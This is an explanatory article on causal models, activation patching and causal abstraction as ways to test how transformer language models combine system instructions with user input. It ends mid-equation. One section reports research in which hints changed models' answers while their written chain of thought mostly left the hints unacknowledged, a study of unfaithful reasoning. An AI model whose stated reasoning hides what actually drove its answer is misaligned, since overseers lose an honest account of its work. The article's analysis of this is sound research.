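# Testing whether causal models describe how transformer language models use instructions and inputs

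## Transformers, prompts and causal models

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A chat assistant runs this network repeatedly, adding each chosen token to the sequence before the next run. Developers who build products on these models usually steer them with a system instruction, which is text placed in the prompt before the user's input. To study how the network combines the instruction with the user's input, researchers describe the process with a causal model, which is a small set of variables and rules that connect them, such as "the instruction selects an operation and the input supplies its argument". They test the causal model by changing the prompt, or by changing numbers inside the network while it runs, and checking whether the answer changes as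 the rules predict.

### How a prompt becomes one sequence

A developer who calls a chat model supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template therefore turns the whole list into one sequence, often by inserting control tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it has. In the documentation's example for a model named Zephyr, the system message is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user message is a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a system marker, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a user marker, the helicopter question, another end marker and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn, from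 which the network continues.

The system instruction is the text the template marks as from the system role. User input is the text marked as from the user, and it may contain a question, a document to work on or a further instruction.

Formats differ between models. Zephyr and Mistral-7B-Instruct are built on the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. Role names also differ. In OpenAI's guide for its gpt-oss models, the "system" message contains the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort, while the text that most people call the system prompt goes into a "developer" message. Anyone comparing experiments across models has to check whether a researcher changed the system message or the developer message.

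The same guide gives an order of priority for conflicting instructions: system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. This is a claim about how the trained model behaves. The format does not enforce the order, because the role markers are more tokens in the sequence. Any priority has to arise from the same computation that handles the rest of the text, and an experiment can test whether it does.

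### How information moves inside the network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one design, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, while noting that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In this design each token starts as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. At every position in the sequence the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer *l* and position *t* as

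$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where *z* is the residual stream, *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* is the contribution of a feed-forward block, or MLP. The vector that the network computes at a given layer and position is an activation.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

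Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Engineers call this restriction causal masking, and it is all that "causal" means in the phrase "causal language model". McGrath and colleagues describe it in causal terms, writing that an activation at a later position never causes an activation at an earlier one. The system instruction normally comes first, so we know without any experiment that the activations over its tokens do not depend on what the user writes next, but the activations over the user's tokens may depend on the instruction. If a developer puts the instruction after the input, the activations over the instruction may depend on the input, but the activations over the input cannot depend on the instruction.

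*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the last position is the only one with access to the entire prompt. In a chat prompt, that position often holds a template token, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and many experiments target it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls the activation at the last prompt token the unique state from which the model can produce the next token. This is strictly true only at the last layer. At a middle layer, later attention heads can still add information from the instruction or the input, so a researcher who alters the last position at layer 10 may not block every path from the prompt to the answer.

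### Causal models, seeing and setting

A causal model consists of variables and rules. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has a rule that computes its value from its direct causes, also called its parents. The rules determine the graph. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from one variable to another if, in at least one situation, changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes what the second one's rule returns. An intervention, usually written do(*X* = *x*), replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves all other rules unchanged.

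An invented example with three variables shows why the notation is needed. A company runs one assistant in two markets. *S* is the language that the system instruction requires, *U* is the language the user writes in, and *A* is the language of the answer. Half of the conversations have a French instruction and half an English one. Nine in ten users write in the language of their market, and the rest write in the other language. The assistant always answers in the language the instruction requires. The graph has arrows from *S* to *U* and from *S* to *A*, but none between *U* and *A*.

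Seeing French messages in the logs and setting the users' language to French give different results. In the logs, 90 percent of the messages written in French received French answers, even though the assistant does not match the user's language. If an analyst instead has every user write in French, which is do(*U* = French), this removes the arrow from *S* to *U*. The answers still follow the instruction, and only 50 percent of them are in French.

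A counterfactual takes a single case that has already happened, keeps its particulars and changes one thing. Suppose that in one conversation the instruction required French, the user wrote in English and the answer came in French. We can infer that this user is one of those who write in the other market's language. By the rules, if the instruction had required English, this user would have written in French and the answer would have been in English. By contrast, under an intervention across all conversations, do(*S* = English), nine in ten users would write in English.

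A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, which is impossible with a human conversation. The prompt produces the same activations each time, because chance enters only when the software draws a token from the computed probabilities. A second run with one activation changed therefore shows what the network would have computed in the same case if that activation had been different.

The distinction between seeing and setting also applies inside the network. A probe is a classifier trained to read some property, such as whether the instruction demanded French, from the network's activations without altering them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a successful probe to an apparatus that works out a word from the ripples left by block letters thrown into a pond. The information is in the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. To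 show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and find that the answer changes.

### The forward pass is already a causal model

A forward pass is one run of the network from tokens to probabilities, and it fits the definition above. McGrath and colleagues treat the input tokens as the variables set from outside, the activations and outputs as the remaining variables, and the network's equations as the rules. They add that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data, which is a separate question. Changing an activation and then running the later layers is an intervention in the sense just defined.

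This causal model is exact but very large. The network studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. If we count only the numbers in each layer's output, its causal model has about 13 million variables for a 100-token prompt and about 1.3 billion for a 10,000-token prompt.

As Geiger and colleagues observe, in a sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. People who study the weather or the economy are in a much worse position, because they cannot measure and set every small variable precisely. But we still lack an account of the network that a person can follow. Millière and Buckner hold that a complete mathematical description would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context.

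The open question is therefore whether a much smaller causal model is also true of the same network. Roughly, the small model is true of the network if interventions on the small model predict the results of the matching interventions on the network. The theory of causal abstraction makes this definition exact.

Geiger and colleagues give a toy case in which a causal model is known to describe a network. The task takes two pairs of shapes and asks whether both pairs are made of equal shapes or both of unequal ones. An obvious procedure checks each pair and compares the results, which gives seven variables: the four shapes, the two check results and the final answer. They choose the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer represent the first check and another four represent the second. The network and the procedure give the same output for all 81 possible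 inputs, and for every swap of these neuron groups' values between inputs. When they train a network on the task instead, its weights do not show whether it follows the procedure, and someone has to search for the variables. Researchers studying a language model always have to do this search, and they usually do not know whether the procedure is the right one either.

### Three kinds of small model

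"Small causal model" can mean several things, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. Suppose a prompt's system instruction is to give the larger of two numbers, the user input is "3 and 8", and the answer is "8".

The simplest causal model has three variables, each a whole text: the instruction, the input and the answer. Arrows run from the instruction and the input to the answer. Testing this model requires only editing prompts, so it can be done even on language models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. However, the test doesn't examine what happens inside the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that any input-output behaviour fits a two-variable model in which input causes output, and that two systems with the same behaviour may produce it in completely different ways.

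Another causal model uses parts of the network as its variables, such as "attention head 7 in layer 12" or "the output of layer 20 at the last position". *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats such parts as mediators, meaning intermediate causes through which the prompt affects the answer. Its candidates include whole layers, heads, single neurons and directions in activation space. A graph of these parts shows where an effect passes through the network but does not by itself show what each part contributes. A head that affects the answer might carry the operation, the numbers, the expected format or some mixture of these.

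The most ambitious model has variables that the researcher made up: an operation with the values "larger" and "smaller", an argument holding the two numbers, and a rule that applies the operation to the argument. Since nothing in the network is labelled with these names, the researcher has to say which part of the activations stands for which variable. The claim can fail because the variables may be wrong or because the researcher may have looked for them in the wrong place. Unlike the other two models, this one predicts what the answer should be after a change inside the network. It also comes closest to what *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation, a causal graph that explains the network and is much smaller than the network's own graph.

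### Activation patching

Activation patching is the basic experiment on a network's internals. The researcher runs the network on a source prompt and saves one activation. The researcher then runs the network on a base prompt, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, lets the later layers run as usual and looks at the answer.

Suppose the base prompt is the one above, which asks for the larger of "3 and 8", and the source prompt asks for the smaller of "5 and 9". If the patched run still gives 8, the swap did not change the answer. If it gives 5, the swap transferred either the source's answer or both its operation and its numbers. The operation-and-argument model predicts 3 if the saved activation carries only the operation, and 9 if it carries only the numbers. One pair of prompts proves little, but with a well-chosen pair, each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

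Often the change is one of degree, and researchers then measure it on a number such as the probability of a certain token. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect through a mediator *z* as

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where *x* is the base prompt, *m* is the chosen measure, *z*₁ is the value that the mediator takes in the ordinary run and *z*₂ is the value put in its place. In a patching experiment *z*₂ comes from the source prompt. If the researcher makes the matching swap in the small causal model too and compares the two answers, the experiment is an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues use the two names as synonyms, but some published "patching" involves no second model, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

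### Where the approach came from

Mueller and colleagues trace the theory behind causal analysis of neural networks to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causal dependence in terms of what would have happened otherwise, and to Judea Pearl, whose work in 2000 and 2001 made causes and their direct and indirect effects measurable. Experiments that altered activations inside neural networks appeared in 2017 and 2018. In 2020 Vig and colleagues used Pearl's mediation analysis to score the causal importance of individual neurons and attention heads, and Mueller and colleagues credit this work with making the approach widely popular.

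Causal abstraction has a separate origin. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the word's various meanings in the field, credits the theory to Beckers and Halpern's 2019 work on when a coarse causal model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Geiger and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in 2020 and 2021 with the interchange intervention. The general version of the theory, which treats patching, mediation analysis and several other methods as special cases, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

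## Causal graphs of prompt, instruction and answer

Researchers test a causal graph over whole texts by writing prompts and counting answers, but such a graph leaves out most of what people want to know about how instructions combine. Some published graphs also contain an arrow that the experiment itself rules out.

### What the arrows leave open

Suppose a developer's system instruction is "answer in one sentence". The user asks a question and adds a request about length that either agrees with the instruction ("keep it short") or conflicts with it ("explain this in several paragraphs"). A researcher writes prompts for all four combinations, samples many answers to each and counts the one-sentence answers. The figures in this table are invented.

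| Probability of a one-sentence answer | User asks for a short answer | User asks for several paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction present | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| System instruction absent | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Adding the system instruction raises the probability by 8 percentage points when the user agrees with it and by 65 points when the user does not. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one cause's effect depends on the value of another. The average effect therefore depends on how many users agree with the instruction. If nine in ten users want short answers, the instruction adds about 14 points on average. If half of them do, it adds about 37.

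The graph for this experiment is "system → answer ← user", and both arrows are correct. But the same graph would fit a network with 0.98 and 0.13 in the top row, where the system instruction adds 8 percentage points whatever the user wants. It would also fit a network in which the instruction makes one-sentence answers rarer. The graph allows the system instruction and the user's request to interact, but it doesn't show whether or how they do. To specify that, the researcher has to give the rule for the answer, which here is the table of four probabilities.

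Most claims about instructions are claims about this rule. If system instructions strictly took priority over user instructions, the top row would be 1 and 1 and the bottom row 1 and 0, so the system instruction would have no effect in one column and an effect of 100 points in the other. Such a priority rule is therefore an interaction, which no arrangement of arrows can express. If user instructions always took priority, both rows would be 1 and 0, and the arrow from the system instruction to the answer would disappear.

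Anyone who reports an interaction should also name the scale. In the network where the instruction adds 8 percentage points in both columns, it multiplies the odds of a one-sentence answer by 5.4 in the left column and by 2.8 in the right. There is therefore an interaction on the odds scale but not on the percentage-point scale.

### The hidden confounder in front-door prompting

Some researchers draw a larger graph over the same texts. In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the prompt and the answer a hidden common cause *U*, which stands for biases that the network acquired in training. Such a common cause, called a confounder, can make two variables vary together even when neither affects the other. They use the graph to justify a prompting method meant to produce more correct answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive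 Tasks in Large Language Models*, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, build on the same idea.

Write *Q* for the query, meaning the whole prompt, and *A* for the answer. If researchers could observe *U*, they could correct for it with back-door adjustment, which averages over its values:

$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_u P(A \mid Q, u)\,P(u)$$

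Nobody can observe *U*, so these methods use front-door adjustment, which works through a mediator. The textbook case is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with a hidden genetic tendency that may cause both smoking and cancer. Here the mediator is the chain of thought *C*, the reasoning that the network writes before its answer. The formula requires that every directed path from *Q* to *A* goes through *C*, that no hidden cause links *Q* and *C*, and that *Q* blocks every path by which a hidden cause links *C* and *A*. Under these conditions,

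$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_c g(c)\,P(c \mid Q), \qquad \text{where } g(c) = \sum_{q'} P(q')\,P(A \mid q', c)$$

The factor *P*(*c* | *Q*) is how often the query *Q* leads to each piece of reasoning *c*. For a given piece of reasoning, *g*(*c*) averages over all queries *q′* to measure the reasoning's effect on the answer, whatever query came before it.

The argument for using this formula on language models has six steps:

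1. Training leaves the network with associations between text patterns and answers that are irrelevant to the question.
2. *U* stands for these associations and influences the answer.
3. *U* also influences the query.
4. The probability of an answer given a query therefore mixes the effect of the query with the influence of *U*.
5. The written reasoning carries the whole effect of the query, and *U* does not influence the reasoning.
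6. The front-door formula therefore recovers the effect of the query, and the best answer is the one with the largest effect.

There is good evidence that such associations exist. When Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B sentiment questions altered to mislead it, every prompting method they tried scored much lower than it did on the original questions. But the argument fails because *U* does not influence the query. In these experiments, the questions come from public test sets, the researchers assemble the prompts, and the weights stay the same from one query to the next.

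If *U* is whatever bias the weights contain, it stays constant throughout the experiment, so it cannot make two other variables vary together. The back-door formula gives the same result. Its sum has only one term because *U* has only one possible value, *u*₀, so *P*(*A* | *do*(*Q*)) equals *P*(*A* | *Q*, *u*₀). A researcher can estimate this probability by sending the query to the network many times and counting the answers.

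Zhang and colleagues also describe *U* as a latent concept, or the result of implicit reasoning, that the network follows instead of its written reasoning. A network can only reason about a query after receiving it, so on this reading the arrow runs from *Q* to *U*. This makes *U* a mediator, and its influence is part of the query's effect. If an irrelevant name in a question pushes the network towards a wrong answer, deleting the name would remove that push, so it is an unwanted effect of the prompt rather than a spurious correlation. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, likewise treats the prompt as a root variable, which has no causes inside the model, because the user supplies it.

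The claim about written reasoning is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues leave out any arrow between *U* and the reasoning to simplify the graph. In a transformer, the positions that produce the answer can attend directly to the query, so the query's effect need not pass through the reasoning. Li and colleagues defend their single confounder by observing that networks often start reasoning correctly and then fail at the last step. This looks to us like evidence for a route from query to answer that bypasses the written reasoning, which would invalidate the front-door formula.

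There is a further problem in the two later papers. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both remark that the query stays fixed while the network reasons. They therefore treat it as a constant and drop the sum over other queries, but that sum is the part of the formula that removes confounding. What remains in the simple case is

$$\sum_c P(c \mid Q)\,P(A \mid c, Q) = P(A \mid Q)$$

which is the ordinary probability of the answer given the query. Their versions for questions with supporting documents also average over the documents, but this does not adjust for *U* either.

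### Where a confounder is real

Confounding does occur when no experimenter assigned the prompts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company logs equal numbers of conversations from two models. Model 1 gives long answers to 20 percent of prompts, or 40 percent if the system instruction says "explain in detail". Model 2 gives long answers to 70 percent, or 90 percent with the instruction. Developers know this, so they add the instruction to nine in ten prompts for model 1 and to one in ten for model 2. In the pooled logs, 45 percent of prompts with the instruction got long answers, against 65 percent of prompts without it. The instruction appears to reduce the share of long answers by 20 points, although it raises the share by 20 points in both models. The choice of model affects both the prompt and the answer, and comparing prompts within each model removes the problem.

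Logs from a single model can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of one part of the prompt. Developers of medical assistants may be more likely to write "be careful" in the system instruction, and their users ask medical questions, which may get careful answers with or without the instruction. The subject of the conversation is then a common cause of the instruction and the user's question. This is a reason to choose the combinations of instruction and input deliberately, as in the two-by-two experiment.

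The best defense of front-door prompting is that it aims to estimate what the network would answer without its bias. Researchers don't need a formula to learn what the network actually answers, since they can observe it directly. Zhang and colleagues want an "unbiased answer", and Zhao and colleagues regard the answer with the largest estimated effect as the most reliable. On this reading, *do*(*Q*) refers to an imagined network without the bias. Estimating that network's answers is a reasonable goal, but every probability in the formula still comes from the real, biased network. The front-door theorem deals with a hidden cause that varies across cases, and it gives no method for removing a constant bias. To separate bias from legitimate influence, researchers have to specify which features of a prompt should not affect the answer and then vary them.

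### What the accuracy gains support

The methods raise scores. Zhao and colleagues measured exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the reference, averaged over four question-answering datasets. On Llama 3 8B, a majority vote over sampled reasoning scored 36.31 percent, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 37.91 percent, and Zhao and colleagues' method scored 40.62 percent. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores were 45.28, 46.34 and 48.35 percent, in the same order.

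Li and colleagues report more mixed results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method scored 79.71 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, against 69.67 percent for the earlier method. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the earlier method scored higher, 84.18 percent to 81.50, as it also did on a test of common sense. Some of their baselines look weak. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a majority vote over several chains of thought scored 30.77 percent, below the 38.10 percent for a single chain, though voting normally improves accuracy.

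We do not think these gains confirm the graph, because several steps in the procedures could raise accuracy under any graph. Zhang and colleagues sample many chains of thought, group similar ones and pick a representative of each group. For each representative, they find related example problems, show the network both wrong and correct reasoning for them, ask again and take a weighted vote. Zhao and colleagues replace names and other entities in the supporting documents and rerun the network. Their formula requires the probability of an answer, but they use a different quantity, the share of reruns in which the answer changed.

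Both later papers remove parts of the procedure to see what each contributes. When Li and colleagues removed the grouping step, their F1 score on the HotpotQA dataset, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75.97 to 68.92. This is evidence that grouping helps, but it doesn't show whether *U* causes the query, since no experiment in these papers changes *U* and looks for a change in the query. The score also compares answers with an answer key, whereas a causal model of a network has to predict the network's own answers, including the wrong ones.

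### Written reasoning as a mediator

Written reasoning may still carry part of an instruction's effect, and researchers can measure how much. Take a question *x*, the same question with an added hint *x*ₕ, the reasoning *c* that the network writes for the plain question and the reasoning *c*ₕ that it writes for the hinted one. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer when the network reads question *x* followed by reasoning *c*. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change from inserting the new reasoning while leaving the hint out:

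$$NDE = E[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,] \qquad NIE = E[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

where *E* is the average over questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint, 0.50 with only the new reasoning and 0.90 with both. The direct effect is 20 points, the indirect effect is 40 and the total effect is 80. The other 20 points arise only when hint and reasoning occur together, so this is another interaction.

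A researcher can paste a language model's old reasoning after a new prompt and run the model on the combined text. The text may be unusual for the model, but there is no hidden confounder, because the researcher set both parts. Nobody can observe the equivalent in a patient, who would have to take a drug while a mediator in the body kept the value it would have had without the drug.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this method to examine a common test of whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network reached its answer. The test adds a hint towards an option the network did not choose at first. If the network switches to that option without acknowledging the hint in its reasoning, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava gave the hint as a Stanford professor's opinion, as a metadata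 tag, or as black squares marking the suggested option and the correct answers to example questions. They tested three small models on three datasets and repeated part of the work on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B.

On 2,376 science questions, the professor hint switched the answer of gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, in 1,427 cases, and the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in 1,181 of them. The metadata hint switched 2,282 answers, 2,272 of them without acknowledgement, while the black squares switched only 69, all without acknowledgement. Across the three small models, the test labelled at least 80 percent of the switched cases unfaithful in every setting.

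These counts are probably too high. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and it found only 31 percent of the acknowledgements in a sample of 100 that the researchers labelled by hand. The researchers therefore repeated two other tests of faithfulness on reasoning that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

The mediation results fit the "unfaithful" label less well. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b-it, the direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect on two datasets, while for Llama-3-8B-Instruct the indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata hints, and the indirect effect with black squares.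 For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, so the reasoning it wrote when given the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

An indirect effect does not show that the network worked through the steps it wrote. As Zaman and Srivastava note, models sometimes state their answer inside the reasoning. If the inserted text contains "so the answer is B", the network may only be copying that answer. A stricter experiment would cut off the reasoning before it names any option. Front-door prompting relies on a formula that assumes all of the prompt's effect passes through the written reasoning, and this assumption fails where the direct effects are not zero.

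### Earlier tests of the graph

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, asked which causal arrows exist between instruction, reasoning and answer. They considered a chain (instruction → reasoning → answer), a common cause (the instruction affects both, but the reasoning does not affect the answer), a full connection with all three arrows, and isolation, where neither affects the answer. They tested whether the reasoning affects the answer by replacing its numbers with random ones or negating the last third of its statements. To test whether the instruction affects the answer directly, they held the reasoning fixed and either paraphrased the instruction or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer.

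The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asterisks mark changes significant at the 1 percent level.

| Task | Corrupted reasoning | Paraphrased instruction | Misleading suggestion | Graph inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −1.8 | −25.0* | −55.4* | Common cause |
| Multiplication | −45.4* | +3.4 | −4.2 | Full connection |
| GSM8K | −72.4* | 0.0 | +0.4 | Chain |
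| ProofWriter (logic) | −9.3* | −0.3 | −1.7* | Full connection |
| FOLIO (logic) | −9.3* | −1.0 | −2.5 | Chain |
| LogiQA (logic) | −4.0* | −0.7 | −4.7* | Full connection |

For multiplication, the evidence for an arrow from the instruction is that the misleading suggestion lowered accuracy by 15.4 points in separate runs where the model was given correct reasoning.

The contrast between addition and GSM8K is large enough to be informative. Wrong digits in the reasoning barely affected the sums, so the model apparently did not use its written steps when adding, while the same kind of change made almost every GSM8K answer wrong. The absent arrows are much weaker evidence. The misleading suggestion lowered the score by 2.5 points on FOLIO and 1.7 points on ProofWriter, but only the ProofWriter drop counted as an arrow. The FOLIO test had 204 questions and the ProofWriter test 600, so the two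 graphs may differ because of sample size. An arrow also requires only one situation in which changing the instruction changes the answer. On GSM8K, an instruction to write the final number in words would very likely change the answer even with the reasoning held fixed.

Bao and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt brought models closer to the chain, that fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback moved them away from it, and that increasing model size alone did not help. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that large reasoning models have a better causal structure in this respect than ordinary language models.

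### Counterfactuals when the answer is sampled

Bao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of tokens, to zero. Zaman and Srivastava likewise had the network choose the most probable token at every step in their main tests. This means the network could have written only one piece of reasoning without the hint. When an assistant samples its tokens, the same prompt can produce different texts, so a counterfactual about a single conversation is harder to interpret.

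Suppose that a network gives long answers to 30 percent of prompts with a certain system instruction and to 40 percent without it. In one conversation the instruction was present and the answer was long. Would the answer have been short without the instruction? The following numbers are invented, but the construction is from Beckers. Imagine that a hidden draw settles in advance how each conversation responds to the instruction:

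- The draw might make 30 percent of conversations long only with the instruction, 40 percent long only without it and 30 percent always short. This conversation must then be in the first group, and its answer would certainly have been short.
- The draw might instead make 30 percent always long, 10 percent long only without the instruction and 60 percent always short. The answer would then certainly have been long.

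Both versions produce exactly the observed 30 and 40 percent, so no number of sampled answers can decide between them.

Beckers avoids the hidden draw by describing the language model as a nondeterministic causal model, in which the causes of a variable fix its probabilities and not its value. An observed answer then tells us only how chance fell given the actual prompt. Every generated token depends on the entire text before it, so a different prompt changes the causes of every token, and the observed answer carries no information about what would have followed. In symbols, for a different prompt *x*\*,

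$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

where *x* and *y* are the actual prompt and answer. To generate the counterfactual, the researcher simply runs the network on the new prompt. In the example, the answer would have been long with probability 0.4.

Other researchers save the random numbers from the first run and reuse them with the new prompt, which favours outcomes close to what actually happened. Beckers gives an example in which 1,000 outputs are equally likely under both prompts. If the counterfactual has to stay close to the actual outcome, the output would certainly have been the same, whereas under the nondeterministic reading the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Reusing the random numbers can make comparisons between models more efficient, but it is a choice about how to treat chance, so researchers should report it.

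For most tests of instructions, claims about probabilities are safer than claims about individual answers. "Removing the instruction raises the share of long answers from 30 to 40 percent" is true under every version of the example, while the truth of "This answer was long because of the instruction" depends on the version. Beckers considers only changes to the prompt and leaves interventions inside the network for later work. In experiments that patch activations, researchers can avoid the problem for a single next token by reading the probabilities before the software samples any token.

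## Stating a testable causal model and choosing prompts

The statement "the model applies the instruction to the input" is too vague to test, because it fits every correct answer, and any wrong answer can be explained by saying that the model applied the instruction badly. To make it testable, a researcher has to name the variables and their possible values, give the rule for the answer, and say which activations carry which variable. The researcher can then predict what the network will answer after a particular swap of activations and check whether the prediction is right.

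### One swap, several predictions

Suppose a system instruction asks for the first or last letter of a word, and the user input supplies the word. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used this task with words such as "moonlight". The hypothesis has two intermediate variables: the operation *O* ("first" or "last"), which comes from the instruction, and the word *W*, which comes from the input. Under this hypothesis, the answer is the letter of *W* that *O* names.

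A rival hypothesis is that the network has already computed the letter at the layer and position under study, and later layers only copy it. This causal model has one intermediate variable, the finished answer *F*. Both causal models output m for the first letter of "moonlight" and t for the last, so we cannot tell them apart with ordinary prompts, however many we use.

For example, the base prompt could be a request for the first letter of "moonlight" (m), and the source prompt a request for the last letter of "garden" (n). The researcher copies one activation from the source run into the base run. The predicted output depends on what information that activation carries.

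| The activation carries | The network then computes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | First letter of "moonlight" | m |
| The operation | Last letter of "moonlight" | t |
| The word | First letter of "garden" | g |
| The finished answer | A copy of the source's letter | n |
| The operation and the word | Last letter of "garden" | n |

The source's letter was n, so if the network answers t, the activation did not simply deliver a finished letter. If the network answers n, the activation carried more than the operation.

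If the source prompt instead asks for the last letter of "moonlight", the predicted output is t whether the swap transfers the operation or the finished answer. Getting t would show that the activation carries something that depends on the source's instruction, but not whether the network has already applied that instruction to the word.

Even the "garden" pair gives n in two cases. To separate them, the researcher can use two source prompts, taking the operation from "last letter of garden" and the word from "first letter of basil". The operation-and-word model predicts l, the last letter of "basil". The three prompts have the answers m, n and b, so copying a finished letter cannot produce l. This test works only if the researcher has already found separate parts of the activation for the operation and the word. If the network doesn't answer l, the researcher may have split the activation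 incorrectly, even though it contains both variables.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, faced the same difficulty when studying how language models look up facts in a list. Their base prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. If the swapped activation carries a position in the list (the second), the network should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the network should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the word "pie", it should answer "pie". All three differ from "tea", the answer without a swap.

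However, "pie" is also the source's finished answer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the answer from the pointer with these pairs. They define the pointer as working only if the word appears in the base text, so a base list without "pie" would separate the two, because only a copied answer would still produce "pie". They report that a further experiment confirmed the pointer.

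### The definition of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues define exactly what it means for a small causal model to be true of a large one. The network is the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, and the hypothesis is the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. An alignment map connects them and has two parts:

- **A partition of the network's variables.** Each high-level variable *X* gets its own non-empty set $\Pi_X$ of network variables. The sets do not overlap, and everything left over goes into a set that the high-level model ignores.
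- **A translation function for each high-level variable.** The function $\pi_X$ turns the values in $\Pi_X$ into a value of *X*. Every value of *X* must have at least one setting of $\Pi_X$ that translates into it, but some settings may have no translation.

Together, the translation functions form a single function $\tau$ that turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model. An intervention *i* on the network matches an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the high-level model if $\tau$ turns the network states compatible with *i* into exactly the high-level states compatible with $\omega(i)$. For example, setting $\Pi_O$ to the value it has on "last letter of garden" matches do(*O* = last).

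The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment map if

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ that has a match}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention *i*, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the high-level model after the matching one. In words, a researcher can change the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the small model. Both routes must give the same value for every high-level variable. Choosing a prompt also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs too.

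The abstraction is "constructive" because each high-level variable is built from its own set of network variables. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map amounts to three steps. In the letter task, the researcher first drops the activations in the leftover set, then combines the thousands of numbers in $\Pi_O$ into one variable, and then treats every vector produced by a "first letter" prompt as the single value "first".

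How the network is used determines how its inputs and outputs translate into values in the high-level model. To translate an intermediate variable, the researcher runs both models on the same input and pairs the network's activation with the high-level variable's value. If two prompts produce the same activation but different high-level values, the abstraction fails. This procedure cannot translate a vector that no prompt produces, which is why the tests take activations from source prompts.

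A network can solve its task perfectly and still fail the definition under a given alignment map. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes two hidden values,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

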